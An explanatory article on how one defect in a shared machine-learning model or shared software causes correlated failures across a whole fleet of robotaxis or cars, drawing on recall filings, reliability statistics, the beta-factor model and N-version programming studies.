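# Fleet-wide failures of safety-critical machine learning and their repair in the field

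## How one model defect reaches a whole fleet

Many vehicles and medical devices contain a machine-learning model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. The manufacturer trains the model once and installs a copy in every unit. Deployed units that run the same model or software make up a fleet, whoever owns them. If the model has a defect, every unit in the fleet has it, and units miles apart can fail in the same way in the same situation. Keeping a fleet safe means finding these defects, limiting their harm and getting a repair to every unit.

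Two collisions in Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 December 2023 show the problem on a small scale. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backward at an angle, so the pickup stuck out from the centre turn lane into the next traffic lane. A driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had a passenger, the speeds were low and nobody was hurt.

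Both cars ran the same software and made the same mistake, which nothing in the second car could have corrected. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because the pickup stayed at an odd angle to the truck pulling it.

In February 2024 Waymo recalled 444 automated driving systems (ADS). An ADS is the hardware and software that does all the driving, within set limits, without a human driver. A recall is the legal procedure by which a manufacturer declares a safety defect and remedies it, often without anyone having to bring a vehicle back. Waymo had finished the remedy, a software update, a month earlier. It reported the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), and estimated that 100%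 of the recalled systems had it.

### Why a copy carries every mistake

Programmers write the rules in ordinary software, whereas a trained model is a fixed calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly feeds in examples, compares the model's output with the desired output and shifts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. The developers then freeze the weights and copy them to the units as a file.

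One can write the model as *y = f(x; w)*. Here *x* stands for what the sensors report, *w* for the weights, and *y* for the output, for instance the path that the vehicle ahead will probably take. Every unit with the same *w* computes the same *y* from the same *x*, whether *y* is right or wrong. Copying the weights therefore copies every mistake the model makes, including those that nobody has found yet. (Ordinary code copies its faults just as faithfully. Waymo did not identify, in either account of the Phoenix collisions, which component made the bad prediction, though developers usually give that task to a trained model.)

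Unlike a model defect, wear affects cars unevenly. Bearings and brake pads leave the factory nearly alike, but load, heat and mileage differ from car to car, so some fail early, some late and many never. Tesla's recall of power-steering systems in early 2025 is a similar case. Excess voltage could overstress components on a circuit board, and the driver could then lose power assistance once the car had stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-092* (2025), Tesla listed 376,241 cars and estimated that 1% of them had the defect. It had found 3,012 warranty claims that were or might be related, about 0.8% of the cars. The failure was not purely wear, since a software update could prevent the excess voltage, but it affected only a small share of the boards.

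Reliability engineers distinguish random failures from systematic ones. *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon drilling glossary that reproduces the wording of an international technical report, attributes random hardware failures to degradation. Systematic failures always occur when certain conditions are met.

If a part has failed in one car out of a hundred, independently of the other cars, the chance that two given cars both have a failed part is one in 10,000. If the cars instead share a defect that a certain situation always triggers, the second car is certain to fail once it meets that situation. Real situations never repeat exactly. The second car arrives at a different speed and from a slightly different position, so its *x* is a little different and the output may be right. Failures in a fleet are therefore strongly correlated but not identical. The strength of such correlations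 is largely an open question even for models that are not copies of one another. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) offers only a starting point for measuring them and working out their consequences.

Recall filings for driving software typically list the defect as present in 100% of units. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, reported that figure for 300 systems in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, after one of its cars misjudged the movement of an articulated bus. It reported the same figure for 950 systems in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* and for 1,194 in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024).

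The same holds for driver assistance, a system that steers and brakes while a human must supervise it. The electric-car maker Rivian recalled 24,214 cars in September 2025 because, according to NHTSA (2025), their hands-free highway software might fail to identify the vehicle ahead. Just Auto reported that all of them probably had the defect. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla listed the share with the defect as 100% for 2,031,220 cars with its Autosteer feature. The regulator concluded that the feature's checks on the driver's attention might not suffice to prevent misuse, which is not an error of perception or prediction. Tesla did not share that conclusion. The 100% therefore comes from the cars' common software, of which a trained model is only one possible part.

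The 100% figure is the share of units that carry the defect, not a forecast of how many will crash. Of the 444 systems in the towed-truck recall, two had collided with something because of the defect, and both had hit the same pickup.

### Common cause and common mode

Long before anyone put a trained model in a car, engineers had names for failures that occur together. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, defines two such terms in its online vocabulary, Electropedia. The entry *common cause failures* (2015) covers failures of several items that would otherwise be considered independent, all resulting from a single cause. The entry *common mode failures* (2024) covers failures of different items that show the same failure mode, whatever their causes.

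If one car loses its brakes through a leak and another through worn pads, the failures have a common mode but different causes. A flood that ruins one car's battery and another's steering is a common cause of failures with different modes. The Phoenix collisions had both a common mode and a common cause.

Definitions vary. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014) gives the nuclear industry's definition, which does require a single event or cause behind the shared mode. The automotive standard ISO 26262 defines common-cause failure more narrowly. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, such a failure affects two or more elements of one "item", which means a system inside a single vehicle.

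These terms matter most to designers who rely on redundancy. They install two channels so that one can take over if the other fails, and a cause that disables both makes the second channel useless. The cars in a fleet do not back each other up, so the harm comes from failures adding up across a city or a country. In a fleet, a common-mode failure means that several units or channels fail in the same way because they share a defect, a design or a service. This meaning is closest to the nuclear definition.

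### Three patterns of failure

A fleet can fail in three patterns, and they leave its operator very different amounts of time to react.

A latent defect is present in every copy of a model but has no effect until a unit meets a trigger, the real-world situation that exposes it. Each unit may meet the trigger at a different time. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars had sixteen known collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which caused an injury. Waymo eventually recalled 1,212 systems, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Minor collisions spread over two years can easily look unrelated, even though every car in the fleet was at risk of having the next one.

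Such a defect can also cause a cluster of failures if its trigger stays in one place while many vehicles drive past. The pickup in Phoenix was such a trigger for some minutes, but road works last longer. On 19 April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones around Phoenix five times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo described both days in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers a recall of 3,871 systems.

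**An outside event can trigger many units at once.** Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to answer questions from driverless cars that are unsure what to do. When a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Pausing at a dark signal to check is a small nuisance when one car does it, but it can block streets when hundreds do it together. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars themselves (Fortune, 2025).

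A whole fleet can stop at once, without any trigger on the road, if it loses a service that every unit depends on, such as a data connection or a central computer. This may have happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when over a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze in traffic, some with passengers inside for up to two hours (Gioino 2026). The cars stopped at the same time, which suggests that they lost a shared service, but the police had spoken only of a "system failure" and were still looking for the cause when Reuters (2026) covered the stoppage the next day.

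If someone recognises the first failure as a sign of a latent defect, the operator can restrict or repair the fleet before most units meet the trigger. A blackout or a lost service leaves no time for this, and its effect depends on how many units are on the road at that moment. The two patterns can also occur together. In San Francisco, the cars shared a rule about when to request confirmation and depended on the same limited staff.

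### Why testing misses the defect

A programmer can search ordinary code for the line that causes a fault. In a trained model, the tendency to mispredict a certain kind of vehicle is spread over a great many weights, and an inspector can learn almost nothing from a single weight. Traditional safety assessment starts from design documents or code. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) consider it ill-suited to components that learn their behaviour from data. They write that errors in such components often arise when conditions in use differ from the training data.

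*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) divides the path to a failure into steps. Limits in the training data or the model's architecture leave the trained model with an insufficiency. A certain kind of input, called the triggering condition, exposes the insufficiency, and the model produces a wrong output. A later processing step may still catch the error or compensate for it. If none does, the whole system can violate its safety goal.

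In Phoenix, the angled pickup was the triggering condition, the predicted path was the wrong output, and no later step kept the car clear of the pickup. The obvious candidate for the insufficiency is a lack of training data on vehicles in that position, but this is a guess, since Waymo reported no cause.

The insufficiency exists from the day the developers freeze the weights. Testers will find it only if they test a situation that triggers it, and in a mature system the remaining triggers are rare. By February 2024 Waymo's cars had driven over 10 million miles without a human driver, and the towed-truck recall was based on encounters with one pickup. A test programme of a few hundred thousand miles would very probably have missed that defect.

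Simulation can speed up the search. Commercial driving software fails so rarely that nearly all random trials find nothing, so *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents two techniques that look for the rare failures directly. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then reduces the failures they find to a few underlying types, or "eigenfailures". These reproduced collisions in both the original scenarios and similar ones, which suggests that they are not specific to a single run. However, the techniques still need training on a wider range of scenarios, and a simulator can only produce a pickup at that angle if its designers have allowed for one.

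Since nobody can list every trigger beforehand, engineers also restrict a system to the roads, weather, speeds and times in which it is approved to work, known as its operational design domain. An operator can change these limits for a whole fleet within a day. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day Waymo excluded more flood-prone conditions for all 3,791 of its systems through weather controls and map changes, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This was an interim remedy, which reduces the risk until the repair is ready.

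### One repair for every unit

A shared defect is dangerous because every car runs a copy of the same model, but this also makes it quick to fix. A corrected model can be sent to the whole fleet as a file, while a mechanic has to replace worn parts car by car. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after two of its cars hit a towed pickup, and had it in every affected system by 12 January 2024, a month after the collisions. When a human driver makes such a mistake, at most that driver learns from it.

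Privately owned fleets take longer to update. Carmakers use over-the-air updates, which send software to cars through a wireless network without a workshop visit. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that two years after the Autosteer recall began, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 Teslas (98.8%) had the remedy, leaving nearly 24,000 without it. In Rivian's smaller recall, 24,150 of 24,214 cars had the new software by July 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V585* (2026).

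An update can carry a new fault, called a regression, to every unit as quickly as it carries a repair. A Waymo release in August 2025 led cars to drive on too early at stopped school buses, and the company reported the defect for 3,067 systems in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

An inadequate repair also reaches every car in the fleet. By 29 June 2026 Waymo had updated all its driverless cars to recognise freeway construction zones better. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that between 1 October and 9 November the cars were involved in eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes, none of which involved a collision. Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide and recalled the entire fleet, which by then had 4,488 vehicles, ten times as many as in the towed-truck recall.

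## Estimating the harm a shared defect does before it is repaired

Sharing a defect makes a fleet's outcomes far more uneven without raising the average number of failures. Usually nothing goes wrong, but occasionally hundreds of units fail. The number of failures a bad defect causes depends on how soon someone recognises it and how long the repair takes.

### The same average with a much wider spread

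Suppose a fleet has 3,000 units, there is a 1% chance that a defect exists, and a unit with the defect has a 10% chance of failing within a year. If each unit has its own separate 1% chance of being defective, as with a badly soldered joint, then each unit fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the fleet averages 3 failures a year. If all the units run one model, either every unit has the defect or none does. The average is still 0.01 × 300 = 3 failures a year, but there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 300.

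The two cases differ in their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Let *N* be the number of units, *a* the chance that a defect exists and *b* the chance that a defective unit fails. With separate defects, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and its variance is

*N·ab·(1 − ab)* = 3,000 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 3.

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 1.7.

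With one shared defect, the variance has two parts. If the defect exists, the count varies around 300 with a variance of *N·b·(1 − b)* = 270, and since this happens 1% of the time, it contributes 2.7. The much larger part comes from not knowing whether the defect exists, because the expected count is then either 300 or zero. Together they give

*a·N·b·(1 − b) + a·(1 − a)·(N·b)²* = 2.7 + 891 ≈ 894,

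and a standard deviation of about 30.

A year without any failure has a probability of only about 5% if the defects are separate, but 99% if the fleet shares one.

In a larger fleet, the number of failures varies less relative to the average if defects are separate, but not if one defect is shared. With 3 million units, both cases average 3,000 failures. The standard deviation is about 55 for separate defects, less than 2% of the average, and about 30,000 for a shared defect, still ten times the average.

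This matters to insurers, who rely on many small risks evening out. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats the software version as a risk factor shared by all cars running it, and each new release as an abrupt change in the insured risk. Jang fitted a model to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, over roughly 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. In the model, a difference of one standard deviation between software versions multiplies the crash rate by about 2.8, compared with 1.5 for a difference between cities. This is weak evidence about the software because there were only three versions, and Jang estimated mileage city by city from Waymo's published totals, so a version that few cars ran may look safe because its cars drove little.

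### Events before recognition and events during repair

The comparison above assumes that nobody intervenes during the year. In practice the operator notices failures, works out that they have a common origin and repairs the model. The expected number of events before the repair is complete is

*E = k/q + N·r·p·T*.

Here *r* is the number of triggers one unit meets per day, and *p* is the chance that it fails at a trigger. For a car, the trigger might be a towed pickup, and for a diagnostic device, a patient of a kind missing from the training data. A fleet of *N* units has *N·r·p* failures a day. The operator notices a share *q* of them, needs *k* noticed failures to recognise the defect, and takes *T* days from recognition to full repair.

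The formula assumes that the operator notices each event with probability *q*, so it takes 1/*q* events on average to get one report and *k/q* to get *k* reports. The fleet then keeps running for *T* more days, with *N·r·p* events per day.

Suppose that each of 3,000 units meets the trigger on average once in 50 days (*r* = 0.02) and fails at one trigger in twenty (*p* = 0.05). The fleet then meets 60 triggers a day and fails at 3 of them. Suppose also that the operator recognizes the defect after noticing three failures (*k* = 3) and then takes 12 days to repair it (*T* = 12). If the operator notices every failure, 3 occur before recognition and 36 during the repair, so *E* = 39. If the operator notices only one failure in ten, recognition takes about ten days instead of one, and about 30 failures occur before it, so *E* rises to about 66.

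| Units in the fleet | Events per day | Events before recognition, all noticed | Events before recognition, one in ten noticed | Events during a 12-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 | 3.6 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 36 |
| 30,000 | 30 | 3 | 30 | 360 |
| 3,000,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 30 | 36,000 |

The number of events during the repair grows in proportion to the fleet, but the number before the defect is recognized does not, because a larger fleet reaches that number sooner. In this example, the two are equal at 250 units if the operator notices every event, and at 2,500 if it notices one in ten. An operator with a few hundred units therefore gains most from better reporting. A manufacturer with 3 million units prevents 27 events by noticing all of them instead of one in ten, and 3,000 by finishing the repair a day earlier.

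The formula underestimates the harm in large fleets because it omits the time people need to recognise a defect. With 3 million units and complete reporting, the third event would occur about a minute and a half after the first units met the trigger, but someone would still have to read and compare the reports. The hours or days this takes should be included in *T*.

*T* also doesn't show that units receive a repair one after another. The number of events depends on the total number of days that units spend running the old model. If the update reaches the fleet at an even pace over some days, half as many events occur in that period as would if every unit had to wait until the end. But if 1% of 3 million units never take the update, together they continue to have 30 events a day, and after 1,200 days they have added as many as the whole fleet had during the repair.

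Real defects can cause collisions much less often than the one in the example. Waymo's cars had sixteen collisions with gates and similar barriers over two years, or one every six or seven weeks. For the 1,212 recalled systems, that is about 0.00002 collisions per car per day. The true figure is somewhat higher because the fleet was smaller at first. At that rate, the fleet would take more than four months to have three collisions. Three million cars with the same defect would have had more than 50 a day.

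The closest published counterpart to this calculation comes from avionics. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, considers a single fault that engineers diagnose and repair with probability *f* after each failure. The fault then causes an average of 1/*f* failures before a repair succeeds. If airlines ground the fleet during each repair attempt, this is the average total over the fleet's life, regardless of how often the fault would otherwise cause failures.

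Bishop's worked example assumes that a manufacturer adds ten units a month, that the fault causes a failure every 10,000 operating hours, and that *f* is 0.1. If the fleet is grounded during the repair, the expected total is 10 failures. If the aircraft keep flying, the upper bound rises to 13 for a repair time of one month, 17 for two and 21 for three, because the fault keeps causing failures in a growing fleet. Bishop acknowledged that certification bodies did not accept arguments of this kind. The average risk over a fleet's life can be low even when its first users face a higher risk.

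Unlike *E*, Bishop's model allows for repairs that fail. Waymo's repair for freeway construction zones, for example, was inadequate. If a repair works only with probability *s*, and the operator must recognise the defect afresh after each failed attempt, the cycle runs 1/*s* times on average. *E* becomes (*k/q + N·r·p·T*)/*s*, so an even chance of success doubles the 39 events to 78. Both calculations also assume that a repair adds no new faults. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, warn that with machine learning the chance of failure may rise and fall from one repair to the next, without a clear downward trend.

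### Why testing cannot settle the matter beforehand

A manufacturer would prefer to prove before release that no such defect exists. The safety engineers Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner worked out what such proof would require for a hypothetical fleet of a million vehicles, each driving an hour a day. The fleet drives a million hours a day, or a billion hours in 1,000 days. If society accepts one catastrophic failure across the fleet in that time, the software may fail catastrophically only once per billion hours.

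Testers need at least three billion failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no worse than one per billion hours, because a system with exactly that rate has a 5% chance (*e*⁻³) of running that long without a failure. A test fleet of 3,000 cars running day and night would take 114 years to accumulate those hours. Waymo had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, according to the company figures that Jang used. At an average of 20 mph, that is 10 million hours, or 1% of a billion hours.

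A comparison with human drivers requires fewer miles. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, according to RAND, a US research organisation. Showing with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. Bishop and colleagues point out that an assessor who is already 90% sure the cars are a hundred times safer than the target rate would need only 69 million, though most of the confidence would then come from the prior belief rather than the driving.

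At its pace in early 2026, Waymo's fleet would cover 275 million miles in under two years. The calculation holds only if the software stays the same throughout. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) notes that such calculations commonly assume a constant failure rate and independent failures, and that software updates and changes in the environment can invalidate both assumptions. A death rate also averages over all causes, so it can stay low while the software has a defect that will harm many people in a situation the fleet has not yet encountered.

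Old studies of conventional software suggest how rare such situations can be. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams's finding that over 60% of the faults in large IBM systems were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. They use it to warn testers against counting bugs, because removing a bug that causes a failure every five years improves safety far more than removing a 5,000-year bug. But a fleet can accumulate 5,000 years of operation quickly. On average, such a bug would cause a failure every 20 months in 3,000 units that run all the time, and 25 times a year in 3 million cars that each drive an hour a day.

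Operators start with a small fleet and expand it as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much further operation a clean record justifies. Suppose an assessor is 92% sure at the outset that the system has no dangerous defect. After a certain amount of operation without mishaps, the assessor can be 95% confident that none will occur during five times that amount of further operation.

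If the fleet stays the same size, one clean year covers the next five, by which time total operation is six times what it was after the first year. If the fleet grows at a steady rate, total operation increases with the square of time, so *t* clean years cover a further *h* years, where (*t + h*)² = 6*t*², which gives *h* ≈ 1.45*t*. Five clean years then cover about the next 7.2 years, or 5.8 if the manufacturer doubles production at the end of the fifth year.

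The argument depends heavily on the initial 92% certainty. Bishop and colleagues find that plausible for simple machines on closed sites, such as trucks in a mine, but not for cars on public roads. For such cars, they recommend the method only for a small fleet in its early period, and a single mishap destroys the accumulated confidence. After an update, the old record may also no longer count. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists methods for applying earlier evidence to a changed version, but some assume that the change was an improvement. Waymo's August 2025 release, which introduced the school-bus fault, would have violated that assumption.

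### Where the estimate breaks down

The formula for *E* treats encounters with a trigger as independent and evenly spread, but triggers cluster in time and place, as they did for the seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area roadworks. If events always came in batches of seven, the fleet of 3,000 would still average 36 events during the repair, but the variance would be seven times as large and the standard deviation would rise from 6 to about 16. Clustering also makes *k* too low as a count of failures before the defect is recognised, because even if three reports may be enough to identify it, seven cars can fail before anyone has read the third.

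The formula fails in a blackout. If all 3,000 units meet the trigger within the same hour and one in twenty fails, there are 150 failures before anyone can start a repair. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, urges companies to prepare for such surges by having enough remote staff for a power cut and a plan for hurricanes and earthquakes. Dependence between failures also complicates the test calculations. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates how much confidence a test record supports when its outcomes may be correlated, taking into account how many failures immediately follow another failure.

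Units also differ in how often they encounter a trigger and how likely they are to fail when they do. In Jang's data, there were 2.9 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco and 10.2 in Austin. These rates include all reported crashes, whether or not a software defect was involved, and the Austin rate is based on only 7.3 million miles.

Such differences matter to *E* because the product of two averages can differ from the average of the products. Suppose half the fleet works in a rainy city with *r* = 0.03 and *p* = 0.08, and the other half in a dry one with *r* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.02. The averages are 0.02 and 0.05, as before. But most of the triggers occur in the rainy city, where the cars handle them worse, so the fleet has 3.9 events a day instead of 3.

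*E* counts a scraped bumper and a death as one event each. Koopman argues that risk matters more than frequency for life-critical systems, and that a potentially severe event is a safety problem even if nobody is hurt, because "getting lucky doesn't scale". One remedy is to multiply *E* by the probability that an event causes harm. In Bishop's avionics example, a dangerous failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an accident, so the 10 failures become 0.01 expected accidents.

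*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in slow motorway traffic, estimates injuries in much the same way. In one example with illustrative figures, an obstacle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, and each encounter has a probability of 0.000056 of causing an injury at the second of three severity levels or higher. This gives 1.1 such injuries per million hours, about ten times what the design allowed for all situations together. In Koopman and Wagner's imaginary fleet, that rate would mean about one such injury a day. The remedy in the example is to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

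The most serious weakness is that nobody knows *r* and *p* until events occur, and the first few events give only a rough estimate of them. Suppose the three events that reveal the defect all happen within a day. The best guess is then 3 events a day, or 36 during a 12-day repair, but the 95% confidence interval for the repair-period total runs from 7 to 87. This interval also covers only the events that the operator notices. If the operator notices one in ten, the true numbers are ten times as high.

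Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, pools records from the whole fleet to estimate an accident probability for each kind of driving condition, then weights these probabilities by the conditions in which an individual car drives. This reduces the uncertainty much faster than relying on each car's own record, and it can show that some cars face an unacceptable risk while the fleet as a whole looks safe. Popov had to use invented data because the accident databases he examined for the United States, Britain and Germany lacked the necessary detail.

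Pooled data help less where the fleet has never driven. For a hypothetical service in Miami, Jang's model predicts between 0.045 and 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold range. Even the central estimate, 0.68, is hard to believe, because it is far below the rate in each of the four areas the data came from.

Developers can try to estimate *p* before any accident by testing parts of the system separately. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with three sensors that brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. Allowing for the small sample, this suggests that their probabilities of missing a pedestrian are about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, two or more will miss the same pedestrian about once in 90,000 encounters. To reach the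 same estimate by testing the finished car, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

The saving depends entirely on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that fog blinds all three sensors together in one encounter out of 1,000. The car then fails to brake about 90 times as often as the calculation predicts, and 1,000 test encounters could easily pass without any such fog. Engineers often use the beta-factor model to allow for failures that channels share, but they still have to find out the size of the shared fraction.

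## Reducing what the units of a fleet have in common

Designers have four main ways to keep one defect from causing failures throughout the fleet. They can install a second model in each unit, so that the unit fails only if both models are wrong. They can add a different kind of sensor, such as a radar beside a camera. They can add a simple checker that overrules the model, for instance by braking when the car gets too close to an obstacle. Or they can run different versions of the model in different parts of the fleet.

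Adding a second model, another sensor or a checker to each unit lowers *p*, the chance that a unit fails when it meets a trigger. But a situation that makes every safeguard fail in one car will still make them fail in the next. Running several versions across the fleet lowers *N*, the number of units that share a defect. Neither approach helps much if the different models, sensors or versions fail in the same situations.

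### The beta factor

Suppose a car has two channels, each able to apply the brakes by itself, and each fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on the same demand once in 100 million. The beta-factor model, which engineers use with the international safety standard IEC 61508, allows for dependence. It divides each channel's failures into independent ones and ones with a cause that disables both channels. The shared fraction is β. If *u* is the probability that a channel fails on demand, both fail with probability

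*β·u + ((1 − β)·u)²*.

With β = 5%, the first term is 0.000005 and the second about 0.000000009. The channels therefore fail together about once in 200,000 demands, 500 times as often as independent channels would.

| Shared fraction of failures (β) | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million demands |
| 1% | 1 million demands |
| 5% | 200,000 demands |
| 15% | 67,000 demands |
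| 100% | 10,000 demands |

In the last row, two copies of one model receive the same input and fail only through the model's own mistakes, so the second copy is useless.

Because the first term dominates, a second channel reduces failures by at most a factor of about 1/β, or 20 in this example. Making each channel ten times as reliable makes an independent pair 100 times as reliable, but a pair with a β of 5% only about ten times as reliable. A third channel hardly helps, since the basic model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel.

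Engineers usually get β from a checklist. The IEC 61508 checklist has about 40 questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity and staff training, and yields values of 0.5% to 5% for logic units and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Those values may be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and recommended values of 11% to 20% for equipment groups where an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%.

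The checklist applies even less to trained models. The IEC describes the method as one for "hardware-related" common cause failures, so it gives no value for two models that misread the same scene.

Dependence can also be described without *β*. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes three subsystems that separate teams engineer with different technologies, because validating the car as a whole would take more than a billion hours of driving. If any two subsystems fail together at most *c* times as often as independent ones would, the probability that a majority is wrong is at most 3*cu*².

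If *c* stays constant, making each channel ten times as reliable still makes the whole system 100 times as reliable. But if β stays at 5%, *c* rises from 500 when each channel fails once in 10,000 demands to 5,000 when each fails once in 100,000. The case for diversity in very reliable systems depends on whether the probability of a shared failure falls with the square of each channel's failure rate or only in proportion to it.

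Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish whether channels fail independently at the failure rates that matter. Showing with 95% confidence that two channels fail together at most once in 100 million demands takes about 300 million demands without a joint failure. A manufacturer with such a record would have tested the finished system directly and would no longer need to assume independence. At higher failure rates, though, researchers can count how often separately made programs and models fail together.

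### Programs that different people wrote

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of the method. In it, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

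The programs then ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed together. One pair from different universities failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

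About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in theory, but rounding makes it fail in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing tends to remove the faults peculiar to one program and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, testing makes programs more reliable but also raises β.

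Some proponents of N-version programming objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages in 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

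Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and they calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

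Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they regard as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, the mean is misleading because more than half of all the failures (10,469) came from one program, which two sound programs can always outvote.

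Voting protects well against one bad version but gives little protection against a misunderstanding that a third of the versions share. The published counts fit a pattern in which about 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Any group with at least two of these programs fails 419 times, and nearly all other groups never fail. A group chosen at random had a 68% chance of having no failures, compared with 56% for a single program.

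A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all three programs came from one model, the figure was 27%. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

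Their programs failed together even more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This is a problem for fleets because most of the triggers that remain in a mature system are edge cases. The best pair of models solved 97% of the problems by voting, while the best single model solved 98%. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the strongest single model before paying for several.

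### How far the errors of trained models coincide

Different object detectors for cars make overlapping errors, as do different programs written by language models. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator and calculated how often at least one detector in a group was right about an object. They counted both missed objects and false detections as errors.

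Two versions of YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, were both wrong in 14.5% of cases. The best pair, FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, were both wrong in 7.1%. Each of the four detectors was wrong in slightly under 20% of cases, so if their errors were independent, each would have shared about 20% of its errors with its partner. The two YOLO versions shared about 77%, and FCOS and SSD shared about 36%.

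Detectors with different architectures can still fail together. Pairing SSD with YOLO did little better than pairing two YOLO versions, and even five different detectors were all wrong in 4.4% of cases. These figures are for single images, and a car takes many images of the same obstacle, so they overstate how often it would miss the obstacle completely. They are also far above the failure rates of a finished driving system, in which the detectors' failures could overlap more or less.

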